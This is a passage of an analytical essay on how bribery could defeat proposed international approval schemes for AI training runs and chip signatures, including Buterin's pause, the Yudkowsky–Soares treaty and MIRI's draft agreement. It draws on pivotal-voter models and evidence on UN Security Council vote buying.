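In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, describes a way to pause AI development at a critical moment by cutting the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial-scale AI hardware would stop working unless it received signatures every week from all three of the major international bodies in charge, at least one of which would have no military ties. Buterin would turn to this only if convinced that making people legally liable for damage was not enough.

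The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies couldn't keep one company's chips running while they stopped another's. A developer who paid them to keep signing during a crisis would also be paying for its competitors to continue. Each developer would prefer someone else to pay, and the same problem makes it hard for the public to finance a fund against a dangerous run. But the whole industry has far more at stake than any single developer, and a few large firms might find it worthwhile to share the cost.

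Buying a shutdown would be much easier, since one refusal is enough. Someone who owned hardware outside the scheme might profit if everyone else's stopped. Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until it was needed. That assumes all three bodies keep signing in normal times, but a bribe to one of them could change that.

### Two draft treaties

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A draft treaty published with the book would give an executive council of fifteen states authority over technical limits, such as how much compute a training run may use. Five seats would always belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the states in the other ten would serve two-year terms.

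The council would first seek consensus on a change to the limits. If it reached none within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. That means eight votes if all fifteen members vote. But only ten have to attend, in which case six votes are enough, and abstentions reduce the number further.

This council resembles the panels in the bribery models more closely than the other proposals do. If each member would lose 10 from a looser limit, the total-loss bound would be 150, but the quorum loss would be 80 with full attendance and 60 with ten members present. The attempt at consensus adds little protection because a buyer who already had a majority would only have to wait a day.

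The attendance rule also makes decisions easier to block. With fifteen members voting, it takes eight refusals to defeat a proposal, but the council can't decide anything if six members stay away. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff, may change some limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Someone who opposed an emergency restriction could therefore make it lapse by keeping six members away.

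Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a much smaller executive council in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The council would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new policy. It could admit other states, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that the agreement stays easy to adapt. According to MIRI's *Summary*, fundamental amendments would also need the council's consensus, and a state could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice.

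Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. For runs in between, the developer's government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute to a technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. This is the only proposal covered here in which named officials would sign for individual training runs.

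Under a two-of-two rule, a buyer has to win over both sides, but the people who sign are inspectors, not governments. Each inspector would personally bear only a tiny part of their country's loss, so the bribe needed could be much smaller than that loss. The agreement limits what a corrupt pair could do. The inspectors must check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can deny a run if it doesn't get enough access to the data, or pause one that has already started.

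Permission can also come through exceptions, which don't depend on the inspectors' judgement alone. The technical body may make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. Some could allow runs above 10²⁴ operations. An exception stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. A buyer might therefore need to influence only one official, provided neither government looked closely enough to object.

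### Signatures, refusals and silence

Here n is the number of approvers:

| Decision | Signatures needed to permit | Refusals that block | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip rules, basic scheme | all n | 1 | current rules apply until they expire |
| New chip rules, k-of-n vote | k | n − k + 1 | current rules apply until they expire |
| Extension of current chip rules by majority | more than half of n | at least half of n | chips lock or fall back to stricter rules |
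| Extension of current chip rules by any one approver | 1 | all n | chips lock or fall back to stricter rules |
| Operating licence from any one major state | 1 | all n | the chip can't be used |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | 3 of 3 | 1 | all covered hardware stops |
| New limits, fifteen-member council | 8 if all vote, 6 if ten vote | 8 if all vote, 5 if ten vote | old limits stay, and emergency changes lapse after 30 days |
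| New policy, US–China council | 2 of 2 | 1 | no change |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | 2 of 2 inspectors | 1 | the run can't start |
| Exception to the training limits | technical body alone | 1 veto | no exception, but one already granted stands |

Davidad's quorum and Petrie's licences are left out because neither proposal specifies how many signatures are required. In Petrie's design, chips stop working if nobody renews their licences.

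### The price of one refusal

Requiring unanimity protects best against bought permission, because a developer would have to bribe all nine approvers, at the full price of 90. But it also lets a single approver block a new restriction. Suppose the approvers want to tighten the rules after an accident, and each would lose 10 if the change failed. A developer who wanted to keep training under the old rules would need to bribe only one of them to refuse, for about 10.

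An approver who doubted that the others would all sign might accept less. If they thought each of the other eight had a 95 per cent chance of signing, they would put the chance of all eight signing at 66 per cent, and any payment above 6.6 would be worth taking. If the developer openly paid two approvers to refuse, and each expected the other to keep to the deal, neither would think their own refusal decisive, so both might refuse for almost nothing.

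A less strict rule makes permission cheaper to buy and refusal more expensive. Suppose each of the nine approvers would lose 10 from the wrong decision in either direction. If seven must sign, the quorum loss is 70 for permitting something and 30 for blocking it. If five must sign, it is 50 for either.

A developer may not have to pay anyone to block a restriction. Aarne and Petrie note that when decisions must be unanimous, the approver most willing to take risks determines how cautious the whole system is, and that a larger group will generally include someone more willing to take risks. If each approver independently has a 10 per cent chance of sincerely opposing a restriction, at least one will oppose it 27 per cent of the time in a group of three and 61 per cent of the time in a group of nine.

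Expiry dates offer some protection against this. If one approver blocks stricter chip rules, the old rules survive only as long as enough approvers keep extending them. The approvers who wanted the stricter rules could refuse to extend the old ones until the holdout gave in, and Aarne and Petrie mention that a group might use this power to demand more safety. But a refusal could lock down every chip, including those in the approvers' own countries. If the holdout doubts that the others would go that far, the threat won't work, and one bribed approver could keep the old rules in place for a long time.

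Bribing an approver to refuse a run is less dangerous when runs can't go ahead without approval. If one of the inspectors in MIRI's agreement takes such a bribe, the world may lose a useful model, but no dangerous training takes place. The same agreement is more vulnerable when its council has to tighten a limit, because each member can veto the technical body's decisions. As drafted, those decisions seem to include orders to pause a run. A single veto could weaken the agreement by keeping an old limit in place, which would protect less as algorithms and data improved.

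### Who decides in December 2026

None of the voting rules in the table is in force. In the United States, the federal government is now closely involved in the release of the most capable models, but the published rules don't provide for a panel vote. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement.

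The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise a mandatory licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that many offices share the work, but the order contains no voting rule for them. The order covers access to models and their release, and does not require developers to get permission to train them.

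In practice the government has gone further. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two of Anthropic's models from public access, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared it for broad release. The Center for American Progress concludes that this amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

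The administration finalised the framework in August but was still keeping it secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished in October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The framework might therefore include a panel that outsiders don't know about. But a few senior officials appear to have made the publicly known decisions case by case.

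An official who decides alone knows the decision matters, but may still be cheap to bribe, because no agency head personally bears everyone's losses. The main protection is the official's fear of punishment or disgrace, which secrecy can weaken. The Center for American Progress warns that without published rules, a president could hold back one company's model while allowing that of a competitor, perhaps one his family had invested in.

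The federal order doesn't settle who decides under state laws, in the European Union or inside AI companies. A company could put a training run to a vote of its board or a safety committee. But a developer that wants the run to go ahead may employ the committee's members or choose who sits on it. It could then promote members who approve the run, or replace those who refuse, without bribing anyone.

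## How approvers differ from miners

In Newman's argument, miners are numerous and often anonymous, and each would lose a small share of a fixed sum. Most published proposals would have a handful of governments or officials approve training runs, and these approvers might lose everything in a catastrophe however few votes they held. Some of these differences make an approver's signature more expensive to buy than a miner's support, and others make it cheaper.

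### A few approvers with known names

Newman estimates that a miner with 1 per cent of the computing power would want a bribe covering about 1 per cent of its future losses, while an approver on the panel of nine would want 11 or 27 per cent covered, depending on what the approver believes. A bribe therefore has to cover a larger share of each member's losses when the group is small.

Panel members may also know one another's views, whereas miners keep even their size secret. If four approvers openly support a run and four openly oppose it, the ninth is certain to be pivotal and can ask for the full 10. That one signature costs the buyer as much as all nine would if no approver had any idea how the others leaned.

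Adding representatives doesn't necessarily add independent approvers. Aarne and Petrie mention that a state with several votes could split them among separate representatives, but they expect states to make them vote as a bloc. If three states held three votes each under a five-of-nine rule, any two states could approve a training run. A state that thought each of the others was equally likely to vote yes or no, independently, would then expect its own votes to decide the outcome half the time.

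Approvers are known by name, so they can be punished, which raises the price of bribing them. Newman warns that bribed miners could hide behind privacy tools even where the law applies to them. An approver can't, because everyone knows whose key produced the signature, and investigators know whose bank accounts and later jobs to check. But a bought signature looks exactly like an honest one. An Ethereum participant who signs two conflicting lists has proved their own offence, whereas an approver can always say that the safety evidence was convincing, so investigators would have to find the payment.

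A buyer can also threaten approvers because their names are known, which is much harder to do with anonymous miners. *A Capture Theory of Committees* points out that an outsider who threatens members doesn't have to carry out the threats if the committee accepts the project. If an approver believes that refusing would bring a smear campaign or a trade penalty, with a loss to them of 4, the payment they need for signing falls by 4. An approver who would otherwise have signed for 1.11 would then sign for nothing.

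Signatures let the buyer check which approvers have delivered. The buyer can check miners too, because anyone can see which chain a new block extends, so panels are more like miners in this respect than like voters in a secret ballot. Dal Bó compares secret and visible voting by representatives who may lose their jobs over a bad decision. If votes are secret, the public can respond to a bad approval only by replacing the whole committee. If votes are visible, it can replace just the members who voted yes, but the buyer can pay extra for decisive votes.

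Suppose each of the nine approvers would lose 10 from the run and 9 from losing their job. With secret votes, the buyer has to promise five of them 19 each, or 95 in total. With visible votes, the conditional offer to six approvers costs only 54. Visible signatures help this buyer unless each approver would lose more than 50 from losing their job. They protect the panel better if the buyer can't make a believable conditional promise, or if they help investigators catch approvers who sell their votes.

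### A loss that nobody can divide

Miners with less influence also have less to lose, because each bears only its share of a total loss that has a market price. But an approver who would die in a catastrophe would lose just as much with one vote in nine thousand as with one vote in nine.

Suppose each of the nine approvers would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and each thinks the run has a 5 per cent chance of causing one. The expected loss from the run is then 50 each, which makes the total-loss bound 450 and the quorum loss 250. For a flat offer with no personal costs, the prices are:

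| Belief about the other eight | Chance of being pivotal | Price of one signature | Price of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signs on a coin flip | 0.273 | 13.7 | 123 |
| Any number of signatures is equally likely | 0.111 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Each signs with probability 0.95 | 0.0004 | 0.018 | 0.16 |

Every price is five times what it was when each approver was certain to lose 10 if the run went ahead, because the expected loss is five times as large. But an approver who is nearly sure that the others will sign would still sign for almost nothing, even with 1,000 at stake. If the loss were 100,000, this approver would want 1.8, while one who gave each of the others a 50% chance of signing would want 1,367. An approver who was completely sure that the run would go ahead anyway would sign for any payment, however large the loss.

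Approvers are rarely completely certain, though, and the more they stand to lose, the more a small doubt costs the buyer. In the earlier example, an approver had a 5 per cent suspicion that the others' votes were coin flips, in which case the chance of being pivotal would be 0.014. That suspicion raises the price of the signature from 0.018 to 0.70 when 1,000 is at stake, and from 1.8 to 70 when 100,000 is at stake.

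Disagreement about the danger helps the buyer. Miners can look up the price of a bitcoin, but approvers have no market price that shows how likely a training run is to end in catastrophe. Suppose each of nine approvers would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Five put the chance at 0.1 per cent and expect to lose 1 each, while the other four put it at 20 per cent and expect to lose 200 each. The quorum loss is then 5, although the approvers' expected losses add up to 805. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the real expected loss is 450, and the buyer can get permission outright for about a ninetieth of that.

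Undivided harm also changes what happens as a panel grows. When members shared a fixed loss of 90, a larger panel was cheaper to bribe. If every member instead has an expected loss of 50, however many members there are, the prices under simple majority are:

| Members | Total-loss bound | Total price, coin-flip beliefs | Total price, any count equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 75 | 50 |
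| 9 | 450 | 123 | 50 |
| 101 | 5,050 | 402 | 50 |
| 10,001 | 500,050 | 3,990 | 50 |

A larger panel of approvers costs at least as much to bribe as a smaller one. Splitting a miner into ten cuts the total bribe to a tenth, but splitting an approver into ten gives each new approver less influence and the same loss, so the total bribe stays the same. The total bribe still falls as a fraction of the total-loss bound, but that bound grows only because the panel includes more of the people in danger.

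Most real runs would threaten both kinds of harm. Some states would lose more than others from a lost market or a weaker currency, and members of a bloc that shares one signature would divide the loss. The calculation for miners fits these economic losses fairly well, but it fits the risk of death poorly.

Many people would not accept certain death for any sum, but people do take dangerous jobs for higher pay, so a small enough risk of death can have a price. A bribe due years after the run is worth less to an approver who thinks they may not be alive to collect it.

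### When guilt and punishment depend on the outcome

The largest reason to expect approvers to cost more to bribe than miners is what they would personally lose if exposed. Suppose an approver thinks that selling a signature brings a 10 per cent chance of exposure, and that exposure would mean a loss of freedom, income and reputation worth 90 to them. Their expected personal loss is 9. If they would also lose 10 from the run, and see a one-in-nine chance that their signature decides the outcome, that adds about 1.1. They will therefore want about 10.1 for signing, nearly nine-tenths of it to cover the risk of exposure.

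The risk of exposure probably depends on how the training run turns out. Few people will investigate an approval that turns out well, while a serious accident would lead to inquiries. Suppose the chance of exposure is 2 per cent if nothing goes wrong and 50 per cent after an accident, and the chance of an accident is 5 per cent. The approver then faces a 4.4 per cent chance of exposure if the run goes ahead, or an expected loss of about 4. If the accident would leave no courts to punish anyone, the expected loss falls to 1.7. Fear of punishment therefore protects better against moderate disasters than against the worst ones.

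An approver can even gain personally from signing. Dal Bó notes that poorly informed constituents may reward a representative for supporting a harmful project. An approver whose country badly wants a new data centre may become more popular by signing, and the buyer then benefits from that popularity without paying for it.

Guilt might seem to be a cost that a seller bears whatever the outcome. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, found that for most people it depends on whether they think their choice matters. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, 10 euros each for agreeing to the killing of a laboratory mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. (The laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus, which participants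 learned only afterwards.)

Of the participants who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups, even though a decisive choice in a group killed eight mice instead of one. All the mice in the group condition died. Group members took the money more often when they thought it less likely that all seven others would refuse.

Falk and colleagues used the choices and beliefs to estimate how much guilt people felt. They classed about 14 per cent of participants as people who would refuse whatever they believed about the others. The rest behaved as if they multiplied their guilt by the chance of being pivotal, as an approver does with the loss L, so their guilt belongs in the discounted part of the price formula. Only the guilt of the 14 per cent counts in full, and no payment of this size was enough for them.

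If each of nine approvers had a 14 per cent chance of being that kind of person, a panel that required all nine signatures would have at least one such member about 73 per cent of the time. Blocking a five-of-nine approval takes five such members, and a panel would have that many only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Students choosing over 10 euros are weak evidence about officials who decide on dangerous technology, but the gap between the two rules is so large that it would remain even if the 14 per cent estimate were well off. Even if half of all approvers were incorruptible, a five-of-nine panel would have the five it needs only half the time.

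Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022), in *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, found no such effect in majority votes. Their participants could take money for themselves at the expense of a charity. In groups of 49, 21.4 per cent voted to take it, compared with 21.1 per cent of people who decided alone. In groups of five, people chose to take the money in 44 per cent of decisions, compared with 51 per cent for those who decided alone. Voters' beliefs about whether their vote would decide the outcome made no measurable difference.

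The difference in how people earned the money helps reconcile the two results. In Bonn, participants received 10 euros for their own choice, whatever the rest of the group did, which resembles a flat bribe. In Hansson and colleagues' votes, participants received money only if the majority chose to take it, so a voter whose vote didn't change the outcome gave up nothing by voting for the charity. Their experiments are good evidence that voting alone doesn't dull people's consciences, but they don't test what happens when a buyer pays for each vote.

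### Rewards that depend on approval

A buyer may offer something that arrives only if the run goes ahead, such as cheap access to the new model for the approver's country. Suppose the reward is worth P to the approver, who will receive it however they voted. Signing brings the approver closer to both the reward and the loss only if the signature is pivotal, but the personal cost applies in full. The approver therefore signs when

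f(P − L) > c, or P > L + c/f

With a loss of 10 and a personal cost of 2, an approver who is certain to be pivotal wants a reward above 12. One who thinks the chance of being pivotal is one in nine wants more than 28. Approvers who doubt their own influence therefore want a larger reward of this kind, even though they would accept a smaller flat bribe.

*Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2006) builds a theory of elections on a similar calculation. Its "ethical expressive" voters get some satisfaction from voting for what they think is right, whatever the result. Such a voter might choose the selfish option if the decision were theirs alone. But in a large election, a selfish vote is very unlikely to bring any material gain, while the satisfaction of voting ethically is certain. The voter may therefore vote for the ethical option even while hoping it loses.

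To test this, Feddersen and colleagues let participants vote at a small cost and then picked one of them at random to decide for the group. With ten eligible voters, for example, each had a one in ten chance of deciding. As their theory predicts, selfish voting became less common when that chance fell, but ethical voting did not. They found enough ethical expressive voters to affect the groups' decisions.

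This motive protects a panel only if its members think refusing is the ethical choice. *Counting on my vote not counting* (Ginzburg and Lekfuangfu, 2022) studies committees whose members enjoy voting for an ethical-sounding proposal but would all lose something if it passed. In the paper's model, under certain conditions, a larger committee or a stricter voting rule raises the share of members who vote yes, because each member feels safer doing so. Results from a laboratory experiment with a charitable donation were consistent with this. A developer who convinced approvers that a run would cure diseases might therefore win more signatures under a seven-of-nine rule than under a five-of-nine rule, although the developer would also need more.

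### Officials who sign for a state

Like the operator of a mining pool, an official who signs for a state controls a much larger stake than they own, so they can be cheap to bribe even when their signature is decisive. Officials would be among the victims of a catastrophe, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Suppose a run carries an expected loss of 5,000 for a state and 50 for the official who signs for it, including the official's own risk of death. A bribe is then enough if it exceeds 50 plus whatever else the official would personally lose by taking it, even if their signature is certain to be decisive. Ignoring those other losses, five such officials would want about 250 in total, while the nine states together expect to lose 45,000.

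Officials will accept even smaller bribes when any one of them can give permission and they suspect one another of corruption. Falk and colleagues describe a citizen who wants an illegitimate permit and needs only one corrupt official to issue it. Officials take bribes secretly, so the honest ones can't prove to one another that they are honest. Suppose each of nine officials thinks every other one has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. An honest refusal then prevents the permit only 43 per cent of the time. An official who would lose 1 if the permit were issued would accept a little over 0.43, plus the personal cost. The proposed chip licences that any one major state could issue would create the same problem if a single official in each state held the key.

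A government can supervise its delegate more closely than most miners supervise a pool operator. If it has given clear instructions, it will notice a signature that violates them, and the buyer will have to bribe whoever writes the instructions instead. Supervision is much harder if the delegate has to make a technical judgement. A government may be unable to tell whether an inspector who accepted weak safety evidence was corrupt, careless or mistaken.

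The buyer can also deal openly with the state. Dal Bó points out that a government seeking votes in a legislature could offer public projects to whole constituencies. Representatives who sold their votes this way would face no anger at home, because their constituents would understand that the votes had secured the projects. Similarly, a large developer could offer an approver's country a data centre, or a government that wanted the run to go ahead could offer it a trade agreement.

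An open deal with the state has to cover the state's loss instead of the official's, but it may carry no personal cost for the official. Say a state would lose 10 from a run and its official would lose 1. If taking a bribe carries a personal cost of 4, a private bribe of just over 5 is cheaper than an open deal worth 10. If fear of prison raises that personal cost to 20, the bribe would have to exceed 21, so the buyer will prefer the open deal. Harsher punishment for officials therefore can't push the price of a signature above 10 if the state is free to sell.

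A regulator may also come to share a developer's view without receiving anything. Dal Bó notes that a regulated firm is usually better placed to lobby its regulator than consumers are, because consumers are not organised. An approval panel would hear from developers constantly and might depend on their test results. Members who saw only reassuring evidence would expect to lose less by approving a run, so they would accept a smaller bribe or approve without one.

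### Supporters, and people who take a bribe as a warning

In Newman's model every miner loses if the attack succeeds, but an approval panel may include members who want the training run to go ahead, such as the developer's home government. Dal Bó leaves such members out of his model because they would only make the buyer's task easier.

Suppose three of the nine approvers would gain from the run and sign without payment, while the other six would lose 10 each. The buyer now needs only two of those six, so the quorum loss falls from 50 to 20. The effect on the cost of flat offers depends on how the six expect each other to act. Each is pivotal if exactly one of the other five signs, which has a 16 per cent chance if each of the others is as likely to sign as not. Buying all six then costs 9.4, compared with 24.6 for nine reluctant approvers. If the six instead think every count of signers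 among the other five is equally likely, buying them all costs 10, the same as buying nine reluctant approvers who hold the equivalent belief.

An offer of money may also make approvers more worried about the run. Miners who are asked to help attack Bitcoin already know what the attack would do to its price. Approvers don't know how dangerous a run is, so they may wonder why the developer is willing to pay.

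Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. In *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments in which they varied the payment for taking part in potentially risky research and asked people how dangerous it seemed. High payments raised "a red flag", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) recounts a Swiss survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in which about half the respondents said they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. When the question included a yearly payment worth six weeks' average salary, only a quarter agreed. Respondents may have taken the money as a sign of danger, or stopped thinking of accepting the site as a civic duty.

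For the panel, suppose approvers start with a 5 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe. They also believe that a developer is four times as likely to offer bribes for a catastrophic run as for a safe one. An offer then raises their estimate to

(0.05 × 4) ÷ (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent

With 1,000 at stake, each approver's expected loss rises from 50 to 174, and the quorum loss from 250 to 870. A bigger bribe might look even more suspicious, so the buyer couldn't always succeed by paying more. If developers of safe runs were just as likely to offer bribes, perhaps because delays are expensive, approvers would learn nothing about the danger from an offer.

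The offer may also suggest that the buyer has already won over other approvers, which would lower the price. An approver who saw a one in nine chance of being pivotal would have wanted 5.6 before the offer, and wants 19.3 if the offer raises their estimate of catastrophe to 17 per cent. If the same approver also came to believe that each of the others was 95 per cent likely to sign, the price would fall to 0.06. A frightened approver could also tell colleagues or the police about the offer, which could stop the run even when a refusal couldn't.

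### Many applications and runs that nobody can undo

The same panel may decide on many runs, which helps approvers resist bribes if they can see how the others vote. Dal Bó notes that repeated dealings might protect a committee even from the conditional offer. If the others would abandon a pact to refuse bribes once someone broke it, an approver who took 0.01 today might lose 10 at the next harmful application.

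Over time, a panel can also get rid of dishonest members. Dal Bó argues that if votes are visible, well-informed voters will remove the representatives who backed bad projects and keep the others, so the legislature should become more honest. A panel could improve in the same way after approving runs that did limited damage, but it would not have that chance after a catastrophe.

Experience can also make people easier to bribe. Falk and colleagues repeated their experiment with a choice between taking 10 euros and having 15 euros donated to a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone were about as generous the second time, but those in groups became more selfish. When members of a group chose in turn, almost nobody donated after learning that someone earlier had taken the money. Approvers who saw a colleague profit from a suspicious signature might likewise conclude that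 refusing was pointless.

The number of applications also favours the buyer because a refused developer can apply again and needs only one approval to produce the model. If each attempt to buy permission has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one approval. But each failed attempt risks exposure, and a panel could bar a developer caught offering bribes.

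A successful attack on Bitcoin also does lasting damage, but users might agree to restore the earlier list of transactions. There is no equivalent remedy once a dangerous model has been copied to computers in several countries. Approvers can reliably intervene only before training finishes, by withdrawing their signatures or declining to renew them.

Renewals make permission more expensive to buy if each one brings a new risk of being caught. Suppose a twelve-week run needs fresh signatures every week, and a bribed approver faces a 2 per cent chance of exposure each time they sign. Over the whole run, the chance of exposure is about 22 per cent. If an exposed approver loses 90, their expected loss is 19.4 over the whole run, compared with 1.8 for a single signature.

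Renewals have less effect on the part of the price that covers the harm. An approver who signs in the first week knows that the panel can still stop the run later, so signing early seems to risk very little. As with Newman's bonuses, the large payments would come near the end. The buyer might have to pay five approvers their full losses in the last week, but probably not in every earlier week.

Waiting until the last week to refuse is also risky. Developers usually save copies of a model throughout training, so a run that loses permission in week eleven may already have produced a model almost as capable as the finished one.

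## Evidence from bought votes

A model's price for a signature depends on assumptions about what each approver would lose and what each believes about the others. In a real case, an observer sees at most the payment. Suppose a voter who loses nothing from the act of selling itself accepts just over 1. The voter might stand to lose 10 from the outcome and see a one-in-ten chance of being pivotal, or stand to lose only 1 and be certain of being pivotal. In the second case, the voter could even be a delegate whose state would lose 10,000. So a low price doesn't by itself show that voters doubted their influence.

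Governments rarely announce that they have bought or sold votes, so researchers first have to show that a purchase took place. Most studies look for aid or loans that rise when a country's vote becomes useful to a donor.

### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats and vetoes, while the other ten members serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so even with all five permanent members in favour, it needs four of the ten temporary members.

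Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid that developing countries received while on the council with what they received in other years. Between 1946 and 2001, members received 59 per cent more aid from the United States during their terms, or about 16 million dollars a year at 1996 prices. Kuziemko and Werker then ranked the years by how often the *New York Times* wrote about the council. Members received essentially nothing extra in the quietest third of years, and nearly 170 per cent more, or about 45 million dollars, in the busiest third.

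Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the council, rose in the year of the election, and fell back almost as soon as the term ended. This timing counts against the explanation that a seat brings aid simply by drawing attention to a poor country's needs. It also counts against the explanation that a country wins both the seat and the aid because it is becoming more active in world affairs. Countries also start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't arrange to be on the council during a crisis.

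The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. Kuziemko and Werker calculate percentages by treating a country that received no aid as if it had received 1 dollar, which makes a move from nothing to a modest grant look enormous. When they leave out the years without aid, the increase in the busiest years is only about 40 per cent. On average aid of 26 million dollars, that is about 11 million a year instead of 45 million. Based on these two estimates, four temporary members would cost between 44 and 180 million dollars a year, which a developer that spends hundreds of millions on a training run could probably afford.

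The United States can also reward members through organisations it strongly influences. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) studied 197 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that temporary members were more likely to receive loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty. It also found some evidence that the loans came with fewer conditions. *Development aid and international politics* (2009), by the same researchers, found that temporary members received more World Bank projects, but their loans were no larger.

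These studies show that a seat brings money, but they don't test whether the money depends on how a country votes. Kuziemko and Werker explain that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and that governments usually know the result before they hold a vote on a resolution. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, objects that donors might be rewarding exposure or prominence, and that votes that are usually unanimous provide no evidence of vote buying.

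### Did the money follow the votes?

Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, went through UN archives and assembled 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 draft resolutions between 1946 and 2015, including drafts that failed. They separated members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year from members that disagreed at least once. Compared with years off the council, their estimates imply these changes:

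| | Members that always voted with the United States | Members that disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| US aid | up 42 per cent | up 1 per cent |
| IMF loans | up 51 per cent | down 20 per cent |
| World Bank loans | up 51 per cent | up 16 per cent |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the difference between the two groups for World Bank loans. The percentages for loans are also imprecise, because countries had an IMF programme in only about a third of the years, and the method is less precise with so many zeros in the data.

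This is better evidence of a trade than extra money for all members would be, but it is still a correlation. Carter and Stone (2010) point out that donors may prefer to help like-minded states, which would vote with the donor even without payment. Dreher and colleagues allow for this by comparing countries that voted with the United States equally often in the UN General Assembly, and the result holds. They concede that something else could still explain it. For example, a government that moved closer to the United States during its term might both vote with it and receive more aid without any bargain.

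Individual cases suggest pressure more directly. According to an account that Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland repeat, the IMF threatened Zimbabwe with new loan conditions after it failed to support one resolution against Iraq in the early 1990s. Zimbabwe then supported eleven such resolutions. The United States cut aid to Yemen after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq. If members vote as a donor wishes in order to keep the aid they already have, any increase in aid understates what they would lose by refusing.

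A rich buyer can also fail. Kuziemko and Werker recount that before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States reportedly promised temporary members "rich rewards" for their support, but the resolution to authorise the invasion never came to a vote. France opposed it and has a veto, so the episode doesn't show that the temporary members refused to sell. Because a draft without enough support may never reach a vote, voting records make buyers look more successful than they are.

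### Paying millions for votes that weren't needed

Temporary members rarely decide whether a resolution passes. Of the 2,530 drafts, only 41 failed for lack of a majority. Suppose all five permanent members support a resolution and each temporary member has a 95 per cent chance of voting for it. A given temporary member then decides the outcome only if exactly three of the other nine vote yes, which happens about once in 900,000 votes. By the formula for a flat offer, the discounted loss would be close to nothing, so the price should be little more than the personal cost.

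If the payments of 11 to 45 million dollars a year really were for votes, something else must explain their size. Dreher and colleagues argue that the United States values unanimity because it makes a resolution look more legitimate. They cite research in which a unanimous resolution raised American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. Any member can spoil unanimity, so each vote is worth buying even when the resolution is certain to pass. A developer seeking permission for a training run needs only the required signatures, and gains little from unanimity unless it also wants public approval.

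Leaders may also weigh the personal consequences of a deal. Dreher and colleagues found that friendly countries tended to receive direct American aid for their votes, while countries more distant from the United States received loans through international organisations. Ecuador, whose president was critical of the United States, served on the council in 1991 and 1992. American aid to Ecuador fell in those years, but its World Bank loans rose from 45 million dollars in 1989 to 213 million in 1990 and 173 million in 1991. It voted for the American position on twelve resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two others. The American and Ecuadorian governments both had reason to fear criticism at home for an open deal. Investigators who look only at direct payments from the buyer could therefore miss much of what an approver receives.

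The payments in these studies went to states, so private bribery of delegates doesn't explain the prices. Members more likely sold because they had little at stake. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland argue that most governments of developing countries care more about a loan than about their vote on a distant conflict. An approver who believed that a training run could kill its own citizens would have much more to lose.

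In other respects the council is the closest real equivalent to some of the proposed panels. It has few members, and their identities and votes are public. The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares would give the same five states permanent seats, though no vetoes. In a majority vote of all fifteen members, each member's vote would decide the outcome 21 per cent of the time if the others voted as if by coin flip. Temporary members under the treaty would therefore have more influence than those on the Security Council, and could charge more for their votes.

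### Small islands and whales

The International Whaling Commission gives each country one vote, with no vetoes or secret ballots. In 1982 it voted to stop commercial whaling, and Japan spent decades trying to reverse the decision while the United States, the United Kingdom and France defended it. Because the two sides never changed, Dippel could test whether a country's aid from each side changed when the country began voting with Japan. A general rise in aid from all donors would not produce opposite changes from the two sides.

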